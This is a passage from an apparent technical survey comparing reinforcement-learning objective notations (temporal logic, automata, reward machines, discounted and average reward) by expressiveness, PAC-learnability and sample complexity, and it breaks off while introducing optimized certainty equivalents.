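# Learnability, description length and planning cost of equally expressive reinforcement-learning objectives

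## How can an objective be written down, and when do two notations say the same thing?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to behave by trial and error. It repeatedly takes an action and observes the resulting state of its environment. Someone must also supply an objective, a standard for judging some courses of events better than others. This is usually a reward, a number attached to each state. The agent tries to accumulate reward, with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones. For tasks with structure over time, such as "reach the flag, and stay out of the water on the way", researchers have borrowed notations from hardware and software verification. These include temporal logic formulas, finite automata, and reward machines, which are automata that output rewards.

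Several of these notations can state the same tasks, but one may need a much longer description than another, or more computation to find a good policy. Objectives also differ in whether an amount of experience fixed in advance can guarantee a nearly optimal policy, and for some no finite amount can. The literature uses "equally expressive" in at least three ways, and which of these differences can arise between two equally expressive notations depends on the meaning used.

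### Environments, policies and scores

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, an initial state s₀, and a transition function P, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. *On the Learnability of General Reinforcement-learning Objectives* (Yang, 2025) uses a small gridworld as a running example. A robot starts in the upper left corner, some tiles are water, one tile holds a flag, and every attempted move has a 0.1 probability of slipping. The states are the tiles, and P includes the probability of slipping.

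A policy is a rule that maps each history of states and actions to a distribution over the next action. Many common algorithms produce only stationary policies, in which this distribution depends on the current state alone. This restriction matters for a robot that must walk down a corridor, pick something up and walk back, because it has to move in a different direction each time it crosses the same tile.

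An MDP and a policy π generate a random infinite sequence of states w = s₀s₁s₂…, called a trajectory. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) defines an objective as a function κ from trajectories to real numbers, and the value of a policy as the expectation of κ over the trajectories it generates, V(π) = E[κ(w)]. V* is the best value that any policy can reach, and a policy is ε-optimal if its value is at least V* − ε.

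That definition makes the objective the function itself, independent of the formula or automaton used to specify it. Most functions have no finite description, because there are uncountably many functions but only countably many finite strings. Popular notations also cannot express some ordinary goals. Yang's example is to reach the flag without touching water and then retrace one's steps, which no formula of linear temporal logic can express.

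A description of "reach the goal" should make sense in more than one grid, so the notations below use labels instead of raw states. A labelling function L maps each state to the set of atomic propositions, such as *goal* or *water*, that are true there. This turns a trajectory of states into a trajectory of labels.

How the agent may collect experience also matters. With a generative model, it can choose any state and action and sample the next state, as in a simulator that can start anywhere. With resets, it can only follow the environment from state to state or return to s₀. A physical robot in unfamiliar terrain has at most this second kind of access. Yang et al. treat acting with resets as a special case of having a generative model, where the agent samples only along its path. An impossibility proof for generative models therefore also covers agents with resets, but an algorithm that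 needs a generative model may be useless to the robot.

### One task in several notations

Take the task "reach the goal" and write it down in each notation in turn.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds formulas from atomic propositions, the connectives "not", "and" and "or", and operators that refer to later steps. Xφ is true at a step if φ is true at the next one. Fφ is true if φ holds now or at some later step, and Gφ if φ holds now and at every later step. The formula ψUφ ("ψ until φ") is true if φ holds at some step from now on and ψ holds at every step before it. The task is written F *goal*. Yang and colleagues point out that several textbook control problems have similarly short formulas. Keeping a pole balanced is G *up*, and swinging a pendulum up so that it eventually stays up is F G *up*. An LTL formula is true or false of a whole trajectory, so as an objective it scores each trajectory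 1 or 0, and a policy's value is the probability that its trajectory satisfies the formula.

An automaton for the same task needs two states, "waiting" and "done". It starts in "waiting", reads one set of labels per step, moves to "done" when it reads *goal*, and stays there. An infinite run has no last state, so acceptance depends on which states recur. Under the common Büchi condition, the automaton accepts a trajectory if the run visits a marked state infinitely often. Here the marked state is "done", and the automaton never leaves it, so it accepts any trajectory in which *goal* occurs at least once.

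A reward machine has the same structure but adds rewards. Yang defines it as a finite set of machine states U with a starting state u₀, a function that gives the next machine state from the current one and the labels, a function that gives a reward for each machine transition, and a discount factor γ below 1. For "reach the goal", the machine gives a reward of 1 on the move from "waiting" to "done" and 0 otherwise. The score is the discounted sum Σₜ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t. If the goal is first reached at step k, the score is γᵏ. Yang's worked example has three machine states because it also has to handle water, and it gives its reward of 1 when the current labels include *goal* and exclude *water*.

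With only one state, the machine reduces to the ordinary discounted reward, which depends only on the environment's current transition. It cannot record that the agent has already reached the goal. If it gives a reward of 1 in goal states, it gives that reward again on every later visit, so an agent may do well by stepping off the goal and back on.

Another important variant keeps the two-state machine, gives a reward of 1 for every step spent in "done", and uses the long-run average reward instead of the discounted sum.

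| Notation | "Reach the goal" | Score if the goal first comes at step k | Score if it never comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | F *goal* | 1 | 0 |
| Automaton | "waiting" moves to "done" on *goal* | 1 | 0 |
| Reward machine, long-run average | pays 1 on every step in "done" | 1 | 0 |
| Reward machine, discounted | pays 1 once, on entering "done" | γᵏ | 0 |
| Discounted reward | pays 1 in every goal state | γᵏ, plus more for each later visit | 0 |

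All five rows are recognisably attempts at the same task, and the top three define the same function. The averaging machine is the surprising member of that group, but *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that it gives every policy in every MDP exactly the same value as the logical objective does. This result does not extend to all of LTL. The paper also shows that, for "*b* infinitely often", no single averaging machine working on labels has the right optimal policies in every MDP. The bottom two rows define different functions, which depend on speed.

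### What a learning guarantee promises

The agent does not know P. It has to learn a policy from samples, and samples can mislead, so no algorithm can promise the best policy every time. The standard promise is weaker, and goes by the name "probably approximately correct" (PAC). Pick an error ε and a failure probability δ, as small as you like but not zero. After some number N of sampled transitions the algorithm must output a policy that is, with probability at least 1 − δ, within ε of the best:

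P( V(π_D) ≥ V* − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the random collection of N transitions and π_D is the policy that the algorithm computes from it. An objective is PAC-learnable if some algorithm satisfies this guarantee in every MDP, with an N that depends only on what is known in advance (ε, δ, the numbers of states and actions, and the objective) and not on the transition probabilities.

The results that follow depend mainly on that last condition. Without it, the learner could never tell whether N had been reached, so the guarantee would be of little use. The condition is also less demanding than it sounds. By a standard inequality, about 26,500 tosses are enough to estimate the bias of any coin to within 0.01 with 99% confidence. The number of tosses needed to see the first head has no such bound, because a coin may almost never land heads.

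Definitions in the literature differ in detail. Yang and colleagues define a stricter grade, "sample efficient", which requires N to grow at most polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, with constants that may depend on the objective. Alur and colleagues instead have the algorithm output a new policy after every step and bound the number of these policies that are not ε-optimal; the bound may also depend on the length of the specification. Yang and colleagues state explicitly that they limit only the number of samples, not computation time.

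### Three meanings of "equally expressive"

On the strictest reading, two notations say the same thing if they define the same functions, so that every expression in either notation has a counterpart in the other that gives every trajectory the same score. LTL's F *goal* and the two-state automaton agree in this way, and so does the averaging reward machine.

A looser definition of equivalence compares only rankings. In a given environment, each objective ranks all the policies from best to worst, with ties allowed, and each notation can express some set of these rankings. Two notations are equivalent in this sense if they can express the same set in every environment. Because this definition leaves out the scores, two objectives that give the same ranking can still differ in how far the second-best policy falls below the best.

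Another, less obvious looseness is that the matching expression may change from one environment to the next. Whoever picks it may therefore look at the transition probabilities first, which a learner cannot do.

Under the loosest reading, two notations say the same thing if their optimal policies agree in a given environment, perhaps only once some parameter is close enough to a limit. The discounted reward machine for "reach the goal" is related to F *goal* in this way. Suppose one policy reaches the goal at step 1 with probability ½ and otherwise never, while a second takes a safe detour and always arrives at step 20. F *goal* scores them 0.5 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the machine scores them 0.45 and about 0.12, which reverses the ranking. With γ = 0.99, the scores are 0.495 and about 0.82, which restores it. The ranking changes where γ¹⁹ = ½, at a γ of about 0.964. In any one finite MDP, some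 γ below 1 is high enough to make the machine's optimal policies optimal for F *goal* as well. But a 200-step detour raises the threshold to about 0.9965, and the detour can be arbitrarily long in an environment where the agent slips often.

Alur and colleagues prove this formally. They look for a translation that takes the states, actions, labels and specification, but not the transition probabilities, and returns a new specification whose optimal policies are all optimal for the original, whatever the probabilities are. For "reach *b*", they give a set of states and actions on which every discounted reward machine, with any γ, fails this requirement for some choice of probabilities. The proof doesn't assume that the machine is finite, so it also rules out rewards that depend on the entire history.

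Yang's gridworld shows the same problem in practice. The intended objective is to reach the flag and never touch water, and the surrogate is a discounted reward with a bonus for the flag and a penalty for water. The optimal agent walks through water if the penalty is mild, but stays in its starting corner, where it cannot slip into water, if the penalty is severe. The probability of reaching the flag without touching water is highest for penalties between about −0.5 and −4 and falls close to zero on either side. The good range shifts when the discount factor γ changes from 0.8 to 0.9.

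These readings differ in strength. Two notations that define the same functions also yield the same orderings of policies, and objectives with the same ordering have the same optimal policies, but neither implication holds in reverse.

### Notations that define exactly the same functions

Exact equality is more common than the discounting example might suggest, at least in logic. LTLf and pure-past LTL (PPLTL) are two well-studied logics for describing finite sequences. LTLf uses the operators of LTL and evaluates a formula from the first position of the sequence. PPLTL evaluates a formula from the last position backwards. Its basic operators are Y ("yesterday") and S ("since"), which can be used to define O ("once", at some point up to now) and H ("historically", at every point up to now). Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024) recall in *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* that both logics define exactly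 the properties of finite sequences that first-order logic can define.

The paper's own contribution is to extend both logics to infinite sequences by quantifying over their finite beginnings, or prefixes. A formula Φ about finite sequences can follow any of four quantifiers: ∃Φ (some prefix satisfies Φ), ∀Φ (every prefix does), ∀∃Φ (infinitely many do) and ∃∀Φ (all but finitely many do). Boolean combinations of these make up LTLf+ or PPLTL+, depending on which logic supplies Φ. "Reach the goal" becomes ∃(F *goal*) in LTLf+. In PPLTL+ it is just ∃(*goal*), because a past formula is evaluated at the end of the prefix, so the objective only requires that some prefix end at the goal. Swinging the pendulum up for good is ∃∀(*up*).

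Aminof and colleagues prove that LTL, LTLf+ and PPLTL+ define the same properties of infinite sequences. The proof relies on a classical theorem of Manna and Pnueli, that LTL can express exactly the Boolean combinations of ∀∃Φ ("infinitely many prefixes satisfy Φ"), where Φ is a past formula. PPLTL+ has three other quantifiers, and each can be rewritten using ∀∃. If Φ has held once, then OΦ ("Φ has held at some point") holds at the end of every longer prefix, so ∃Φ ("some prefix satisfies Φ") is equivalent to ∀∃(OΦ). Similarly, ∀Φ ("every prefix satisfies Φ") is equivalent to ∀∃(HΦ), where HΦ means that Φ has held at every point so far. Finally, ∃∀Φ ("all but finitely many prefixes satisfy Φ") is the negation of ∀∃(¬Φ). PPLTL+ is therefore as expressive as LTL, and so is LTLf+, because LTLf and PPLTL define the same properties of finite sequences.

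Two formulas can look like translations of each other but express different objectives. The LTL formula F *goal* ∧ G ¬*water* forbids water forever, including after the robot has reached the flag. The LTLf+ formula ∃(F *goal* ∧ G ¬*water*) puts a quantifier in front of the same symbols and requires only that some prefix include the goal and no water, so the robot may enter water after that prefix. The two notations are equally expressive, so each can express both objectives, but a translator still has to check which one they have written.

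Finite automata on infinite sequences recognise the omega-regular languages, and LTL can express only some of these. *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (Boker, Lehtinen and Sickert, 2022) states that LTL can express exactly the languages recognised by counter-free automata. An automaton is counter-free if, whenever reading a word several times in a row returns it to the state it started from, reading the word once does too, which means it cannot keep count by going round a cycle of states.

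The standard example of what this rules out is "*p* at every even step", with no condition on the odd steps. An automaton can express this by alternating between two states, "even" and "odd", and moving to a dead state if *p* is missing in "even". Starting from "even", it returns there after reading *p* twice but not after reading it once, so it counts modulo 2. The obvious LTL formula, *p* ∧ G(*p* → XX*p*), is too strong, because if *p* happens to hold at step 1, it must then hold at every odd step.

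No other formula can express "*p* at every even step" either. This follows from a fact that Boker and colleagues state as folklore. Let n be the depth to which a formula nests its temporal operators. If a sequence contains a block repeated more than n times in a row, changing the number of repetitions to any other number above n does not change the formula's truth value. Consider sequences in which *p* holds everywhere except at a single step i. They satisfy "*p* at every even step" exactly when i is odd. The steps before the exception are i repetitions of the same letter, so the formula must have the same truth value for i = n + 1 and i = n + 2. One of these numbers is odd and the other is even, so the formula has the wrong truth value for one of the two sequences.

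The gap is real but narrow, and it can be closed. Aminof and colleagues note that replacing LTLf with LDLf, a richer logic for finite sequences, extends their construction to all omega-regular properties.

Two descriptions of the same function can differ greatly in size. For example, translating a formula from LTLf to PPLTL, or from PPLTL to LTLf, can make it exponentially longer.

### Seventeen formalisms and their orderings

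The main reference for the looser reading, in which only rankings count, is *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023). It defines formalism X as at least as expressive as formalism Y if, in every finite environment, X can produce every ordering of policies that Y can. It compares 17 formalisms and settles whether this relation holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs. The paper uses orderings rather than optimal policies because training often stops short of the optimum, and an objective that ranks the imperfect policies correctly is more likely to give a useful signal along the way.

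Discounted reward machines, LTL and limit-average reward are mutually incomparable, meaning that each can express some ordering that the other two cannot. The reason is simple in each case.

A small change in a policy can change its LTL value abruptly, whereas its value under a discounted reward machine varies continuously. Suppose an agent stands next to the goal and, at each step, walks to it with probability q or stays put. Under F *goal*, every q above zero has value 1, because the agent eventually reaches the goal, while q = 0 has value 0. Under the discounted machine, the value is qγ / (1 − γ(1 − q)), which approaches 0 as q does. Choosing different rewards would not help. To match LTL's ordering, a machine would have to give every positive q the same value, and by continuity q = 0 would have that value too, although LTL ranks it lower. Limit-average reward avoids this problem because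 it can also be discontinuous in the policy.

An LTL formula scores each trajectory either 1 or 0. In a deterministic environment, a deterministic policy produces a single trajectory, so at least two of any three such policies must tie, and LTL cannot rank all three strictly. Discounted and limit-average reward can give three such policies different scores.

Policies that differ at first and then settle into the same behaviour get the same limit-average reward. LTL and discounted reward can both distinguish such policies. The averaging machine for "reach the goal" does not contradict this, because its state records that the goal has been reached, whereas the limit-average formalism compared here attaches rewards to the environment's own transitions and has no machine state.

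Together, these results show that LTL and ordinary discounted reward are not equally expressive, even when only the ordering of policies counts. Each can express orderings that the other cannot. The claim that a temporal formula and a discounted reward "express the same task" can therefore be true only in the loosest of the three senses, in which the best policies coincide in some environments or near some limit.

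The comparison covers only stationary policies, which suits LTL poorly because its optimal policies generally need memory. Subramani and colleagues say that many but not all of their results carry over to policies with memory. The separations above carry over because an ordering of all policies contains an ordering of the stationary ones, so a notation that cannot produce the smaller ordering cannot produce the larger one.

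Some of the 17 formalisms are not functions on trajectories. One of them can express the objective of making an event happen with probability at least one half, with no preference between probabilities above that. No scoring of individual trajectories can express this, because a score that favours the event always favours making it more likely. The definition used here excludes such objectives. The formalisms at the top of the ranking can express everything that those below them can, but according to the paper, probably none of them is tractable to optimise in general. The paper does not examine the trade-off between expressive power and tractability.

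### Sample needs belong to the function

Suppose two descriptions, such as an LTL formula and an automaton, define the same function κ. The value of a policy depends only on κ, the policy and the MDP, so both descriptions give the same best value V*, the same set of ε-optimal policies and the same PAC inequality.

Suppose an algorithm meets the PAC guarantee for the formula with N samples. A learner given the automaton instead can translate it into the formula and then run that algorithm. The translation may take a very long time, but it uses no samples, and the definition counts only samples, so N is still enough. The same argument works in the other direction, so both notations need the same number of samples in principle. If two notations define the same functions, they can differ only in the length of their descriptions and the amount of computation they require.

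The argument assumes that the learner knows the objective. Alur and colleagues observe that a logical specification is normally available in advance, whereas the agent often has to discover rewards during exploration. An agent that must learn its objective from experience may well need more data, but that is because it has been given less information, not because of the notation. The argument also concerns the best possible algorithm. A particular algorithm that builds its internal state from the automaton it receives could waste samples if that automaton is needlessly large. And where a definition lets the sample bound grow with the length of the specification, as the mistake-counting one does, the bound can change with the notation even though the number of samples needed stays the same.

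The principle also implies that if one objective is PAC-learnable and another is not, they cannot be the same function. Discounted reward is learnable and F *goal* is not, so no discounted reward scores trajectories exactly as F *goal* does. The averaging reward machine defines the same function as F *goal*, so it must also be unlearnable. This fits the older observation, which Yang and colleagues cite, that average-reward problems have no learning guarantees without extra assumptions about the environment.

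No similar guarantee holds for objectives that share only their optimal policies. PAC learning guarantees a near-optimal policy, and two objectives can have the same optimal policies but completely different sets of other near-optimal policies. The discounted machine is learnable for any fixed γ, and in any given MDP a high enough γ yields an optimal policy for F *goal*. But the γ required depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner does not know.

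## Why can discounted reward be learned from a finite sample?

For any fixed discount factor γ below 1, discounted reward is PAC-learnable because rewards after some step barely affect the discounted total. Over the steps before that, small errors in the learner's estimate of the environment cause only small errors in the values it computes.

### The effective horizon

Let every reward lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that two trajectories agree for their first H steps. Their scores can differ only through the rewards from step H onwards. The difference is largest if one trajectory earns 1 at every later step and the other earns 0, so it is at most

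γᴴ + γᴴ⁺¹ + γᴴ⁺² + … = γᴴ / (1 − γ)

The effective horizon for an error ε is the smallest H that brings this below ε. For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, we need 0.9ᴴ ≤ 0.001, which first happens at H = 66. For γ = 0.99, we need 0.99ᴴ ≤ 0.0001, and H rises to 917. In general, H must be at least ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))) / ln(1/γ). When γ is close to 1, ln(1/γ) is close to 1 − γ, so the horizon is roughly ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))) / (1 − γ). Many papers drop the logarithm and call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon.

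The number 1/(1 − γ) is also the largest possible score, which an agent gets by earning 1 at every step. It is also the average length of an episode that ends with probability 1 − γ after each step. Discounting is equivalent to ending the episode at random in this way, because the episode is still running at step t with probability γᵗ.

H depends on ε, γ and the range of the rewards, all of which the learner knows. No such H exists for F *goal*, because two trajectories can be identical for any finite number of steps and one can still score 0 and the other 1.

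### From a slightly wrong model to a nearly optimal policy

A finite horizon alone does not guarantee that a finite sample is enough, because the learner still has to estimate the transition probabilities, and its errors might compound over 917 steps.

The most direct method is the one that *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (Zurek and Chen, 2026) calls the plug-in approach. The learner uses a generative model to draw n next states for every state-action pair. It estimates P by the observed frequencies P̂, then computes the best policy for the estimated MDP. The rewards are known, so P̂ is the only source of error.

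To see how bad the resulting policy can be, write V\*(s) for the best expected score from state s, and Q\*(s, a) for the best expected score if the agent takes action a first. These satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′), where V\*(s′) = maxₐ′ Q\*(s′, a′)

The estimated MDP has its own values Q̂\* and V̂\*, which satisfy the same equation with P̂ in place of P.

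For a single step, the learner needs an accurate average of V\* over the next states, not an accurate estimate of every transition probability. V\* lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so overlooking a state that occurs once in a million draws changes that average by at most a millionth of 1/(1 − γ). Because V\* is bounded, Hoeffding's inequality also applies, and the average over n samples differs from the true average by more than α with probability at most 2 exp(−2nα²(1 − γ)²). This bound holds for every distribution over next states, so it doesn't depend on the unknown transition probabilities.

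Now let D be the largest gap between Q̂\* and Q\* over all states and actions. At any state and action, the gap has two causes. The learner averages with P̂ instead of P, which costs at most α, and it averages V̂\* instead of V\*, which costs at most D. Both costs come one step later, so γ multiplies them:

D ≤ γ(α + D), and therefore D ≤ γα / (1 − γ)

The errors add up from step to step, but each step counts only γ times as much as the one before. The total therefore stays below α/(1 − γ) even though the trajectory never ends.

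The learner then picks, in each state, the action with the highest Q̂\*. Both the chosen action and the best one may be misjudged by D, so the choice loses at most 2D compared with the best action. It may lose this much at every step, for a discounted total of 2D/(1 − γ), which is at most 2γα/(1 − γ)². Setting this equal to ε, and splitting the failure probability δ evenly among the |S||A| pairs of a state and an action, gives

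n = 2γ² ln(2|S||A|/δ) / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²)

samples for each pair. Every quantity on the right is known in advance, so discounted reward is PAC-learnable. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, take essentially this route for a wider family of objectives. For ordinary expected reward, their general bound works out to the same sixth power.

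### How many samples are really necessary?

The sixth power is pessimistic. Part of the excess comes from treating V\* at the next state as if it could swing by the full 1/(1 − γ) at every step. The score of the whole trajectory can only swing by 1/(1 − γ) in total, so the variances that successive steps contribute add up to no more than about 1/(1 − γ)². An analysis that uses this fact, and that handles the choice of actions more carefully, replaces the sixth power with a third. The total number of samples is then of order

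|S||A| / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

up to logarithms.

A small example shows why no method can avoid the cube of 1/(1 − γ). Take γ = 0.99 and a state that gives a reward of 1 per step until the agent leaves it, and no reward afterwards. If the agent leaves with probability 0.010 per step, the state's value is about 50.3. If the probability is 0.011, the value is about 47.9. Telling these two cases apart takes on the order of 0.01/0.001² = 10,000 samples. In general, when the exit probability is near 1 − γ, changing it by α changes the value by about α/(1 − γ)², up to a constant, and detecting the change takes about (1 − γ)/α² samples. Setting α = ε(1 − γ)², which changes the value by about ε, makes this 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples. The factor |S||A| arises because each state-action pair may contain a difference of this kind, and samples from one pair give no information about another.

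Azar and Munos (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, gave the first upper and lower bounds of this form, for the task of estimating Q\*. Guarantees for finding a good policy took longer, because the early ones covered only very small errors. Zurek and Chen's overview lists a 2013 bound that holds for ε up to √(1/((1 − γ)|S|)). With γ = 0.99 and 10,000 states, that is an error of 0.1 on a scale that runs to 100. A 2020 bound reaches ε = 10 on the same scale. Larger errors sound unimportant, but they are all that a learner with few samples can hope for. Zurek and Chen now cover the whole range. They prove that

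n = 37² ln(16|S||A|/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples per pair are enough for every ε up to 1/(1 − γ). The learner may solve the estimated MDP by any method it likes, provided that it solves it almost exactly.

The number of samples needed must grow at least as the cube of 1/(1 − γ), whether learners fix their sampling plan in advance or choose each query based on earlier results. In 2013 Azar and his co-authors claimed this lower bound for estimating Q\*, but Zurek and Chen report gaps in that proof. They prove a lower bound for finding a good policy, which matches their upper bound up to a constant for learners that fix their sampling plan in advance. For learners that choose each query based on earlier results, *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) proves that success with probability ¾ takes at least (|S| − 2)|A| / (12288(1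 − γ)³ε²) samples, for γ of at least ½ and ε up to 1/(64(1 − γ)).

Bounds that match up to a constant can still be far apart. For a grid with 20 states and 5 actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and a success probability of ¾, Zurek and Chen's guarantee requires about 120 billion samples, while the lower bound with the explicit constant is about 730. The formulas reliably show how the number of samples grows, but they are nearly useless for estimating how many a particular problem needs. They also describe the best available method, which may not be the one in use. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that standard versions of Q-learning, which estimates Q\* directly without first building a model, fall short of the optimal rate in some regimes.

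The table shows the growth for 100 pairs of a state and an action, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| γ | Largest score, 1/(1 − γ) | Effective horizon for error 0.01 | Cubed factor | Samples, error 0.01 | Samples, error 1% of the largest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 66 | 10³ | 10⁹ | 10⁷ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 917 | 10⁶ | 10¹² | 10⁸ |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 11,508 | 10⁹ | 10¹⁵ | 10⁹ |

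If the permitted error is fixed, each extra 9 in the discount factor multiplies the required sample size by a thousand. Much of this increase comes from the change in scale, since an error of 0.01 is a thousandth of the largest score in the top row and a hundred-thousandth in the bottom row. If the permitted error grows with the largest score, two of the three powers cancel and each extra 9 multiplies the sample size by only ten.

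For long-run average reward, Zurek and Chen prove upper and lower bounds of order |S||A|D/ε² on the number of samples needed, again up to a logarithm, in MDPs where the agent can get from any state to any other. D is the diameter, the expected travel time between the two states that are hardest to connect, using the best policy for the trip. It has a role similar to that of 1/(1 − γ) under discounting, but a designer chooses γ, whereas D depends on the transition probabilities. If the only way into some state is an action that works once in a million attempts, D is at least a million. A learner that doesn't know how large D is can't use the bound to fix a number of samples in advance.

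### Continuity as a general test

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) extends the horizon argument from sums of rewards to objectives of any form. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for every ε > 0, there is an H such that any two trajectories that agree for their first H steps have scores within ε of each other. The paper proves that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable. A designer can test for uniform continuity by examining only the scoring function, without considering environments, policies or algorithms.

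The proof converts the objective into a finite-horizon reward problem, in which the agent acts for H steps and then starts again. Given ε, let H be large enough that κ differs by at most ε/3 between any two trajectories that agree for the first H steps. The proof then replaces κ with a cut-off objective κ̃ that depends only on the first H steps. Its value is the value of κ on a trajectory that begins with those H steps and continues in some arbitrary way, for instance by repeating one fixed state and action forever. This trajectory agrees with the real one for H steps, so κ̃ and κ differ by at most ε/3.

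The cut-off score may still depend on everything that happened in those H steps, whereas standard algorithms expect a reward that depends on the current state. Yang and colleagues therefore treat the whole history as the state. The new problem pays nothing until step H and then pays κ̃. They solve it with ORLC, an existing PAC algorithm for finite-horizon problems, which can return a policy within ε/3 of the best for κ̃. Translating back to κ costs at most ε/3 for the returned policy and ε/3 for the best policy, so the total loss is at most ε. (The paper works with ε/2 and misses one of these three errors, but this affects only the constants.)

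The theorem assumes a learner that can only act and reset, so it covers the robot that cannot choose its starting state. Resets are enough because a state that the agent can hardly ever reach within H steps can hardly affect an H-step score, so the learner does not need to learn about it.

The proof shows that some finite number of samples is enough, but that number may be impractically large. With 100 state-action pairs and H = 66, there are 10¹³² complete histories. Ordinary discounted reward avoids this problem because the current state contains everything relevant to future rewards. For a reward machine, the environment's state and the machine's state together contain this information.

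So far the learner has had κ as an oracle that returns the exact score of an infinite trajectory with no computation, but an actual algorithm needs a program to compute the score. Yang and colleagues call an objective computable if some program can take a number n, read a trajectory as an endless stream, and return a rational number within 2⁻ⁿ of the score. Such a program must stop, so it reads only finitely many steps, which forces the objective to be uniformly continuous. The learner can find H by running the program on every sequence of length 1, then of length 2, and so on, moving to the next length whenever the program tries to read past the end of a sequence. The first length at which this never happens is a sufficient H. Their second theorem follows, that a computable objective is PAC-learnable with a bound on the number of computation steps as well as on the number of samples.

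Continuity alone is not enough for this stronger conclusion. Suppose the score is the sum of cₜ2⁻ᵗ over all steps t at which *p* holds, where cₜ is 1 if the t-th computer program eventually halts and 0 if it runs forever. The steps from H onwards contribute at most 2¹⁻ᴴ, so the objective is uniformly continuous and a finite number of samples suffices. But a program that calculated this score would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. A later part of Yang's thesis covers uncomputable objectives, approximating them by sequences of computable ones under a weaker guarantee.

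### Three notations that pass the test

Yang and colleagues apply the test to three notations whose learnability had been an open question. The simplest is the discounted reward machine. If no reward exceeds r_max in size, the steps from H onwards contribute at most r_maxγᴴ/(1 − γ). A program can therefore run the machine for H steps, add up the discounted rewards and stop. This bound does not depend on the number of machine states, so adding memory does not lengthen the horizon. The horizon is shorter for the two-state machine that gives a reward of 1 once, on reaching the goal. At most one reward remains at any time, so the steps from H onwards contribute at most γᴴ, and keeping the error within 0.01 takes 44 steps at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99.

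Bozkurt and colleagues proposed the next objective in 2020 as a surrogate for LTL. They translate a formula into a Büchi automaton that has optional jumps, at certain points, from an initial part to an accepting part. After a jump, the automaton is deterministic. The objective has two discount factors. Entering an accepting state gives a reward of 1 − γ₁ and multiplies all later rewards by γ₁. Entering any other state gives no reward and multiplies all later rewards by γ₂. The score is based on the best possible jumps.

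If g is the larger of γ₁ and γ₂, the part of the score beyond H steps is at most gᴴ⁻¹/(1 − g). A program can try every sequence of H jumps, score each over H steps and keep the best, so the objective is computable and hence learnable. Yang and colleagues state that the same strategy works for several similar surrogates. The guarantee holds for each fixed choice of γ₁ and γ₂, but these surrogates agree with the original formula about the optimal policy only as such parameters approach a limit, and the theorem does not cover the limit itself.

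The remaining notation is geometric linear temporal logic (GLTL), which Littman and colleagues introduced in 2017. It keeps the formulas of LTL but gives "eventually", "always" and "until" a random deadline. At every step, each of these operators expires with probability θ, which the formula specifies. F_θ *goal* is true if the agent reaches the goal before the operator expires, and G_θ *up* is true if the pole stays up until the operator expires. The score of a trajectory is the probability, over the random expiry times alone, that the formula is true. With θ = 0.1, a trajectory in which the pole first falls at step 20 scores 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88, under G_θ *up* and 0 under G *up*.

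To prove that GLTL objectives are uniformly continuous, Yang and colleagues consider the event that all the operators in a formula expire at the same step. Nothing after that step can affect the result. For a formula with m expiring operators, the probability that no such step occurs among the first H is (1 − θ₁θ₂⋯θₘ)ᴴ, which tends to zero as H grows. The horizon this bound gives increases quickly with the number of operators. With every θ equal to 0.1 and an error of 0.01, it is 44 for one operator, 459 for two and 4,603 for three. The true horizon can be much shorter, because later steps can stop affecting the result even if the operators don't expire together. For example, the true horizon for F_θ *a* ∧ F_θ *b* is still 44.

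For "reach the goal", these notations express the same objective when their parameters match. If the agent first reaches the goal at step k, the discounted reward machine gives γᵏ. Bozkurt's surrogate gives γ₂ᵏ, because the rewards of 1 − γ₁ in the accepting state add up to 1. GLTL gives (1 − θ)ᵏ, the probability that the operator has not expired after k steps. With γ = γ₂ = 1 − θ, all three define the same function on trajectories and therefore have identical sample requirements.

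### A learnable objective that fails the test

Uniform continuity is sufficient for learnability but not necessary. Yang and colleagues give a counterexample with two labels, *a* and *b*. Their objective gives a score of 0 to the infinite sequence ŵ = *abaabaaab*…, in which the runs of *a* keep getting longer, and a score of 1 to every other sequence. It is not continuous, because a trajectory can follow ŵ for any number of steps, then depart from it and score 1 instead of 0.

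Yet a learner can solve it without drawing any samples, by returning any stationary policy. In a finite environment, a stationary policy produces a finite Markov chain, which cannot keep track of ever longer runs. The chain therefore generates ŵ with probability 0, so the policy has value 1, the highest possible. The paper also claims that every policy is optimal. This is too strong, because a policy that remembers its entire history could generate ŵ in an environment that let it choose each letter. But the learner never has to return such a policy, so the counterexample stands.

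It is an artificial objective, and Yang and colleagues know of no published objective like it. They conjecture that most, and perhaps all, PAC-learnable objectives in the literature are continuous.

### Discounting with an attitude to risk

All of this assumes that a policy's value is an expected score. Someone planning medical treatment or managing investments may want to give extra weight to bad outcomes, and Mortensen and Talebi examine what happens to learnability when they do. They use a family of risk measures called optimized certainty equivalents (OCEs). For an uncertain payoff X and a utility function u, the definition is

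OCE(X) = sup over η of ( η + E[u(X − η)] )

One way to read this is that a person withdraws a fixed amount η from X in advance and judges the uncertain remainder by u. The OCE is the value of the best withdrawal. The function u is concave and never decreases, with u(0) = 0 and a slope of 1 at zero (or, if u has a kink there, a range of slopes that includes 1). Different choices of u produce familiar criteria:

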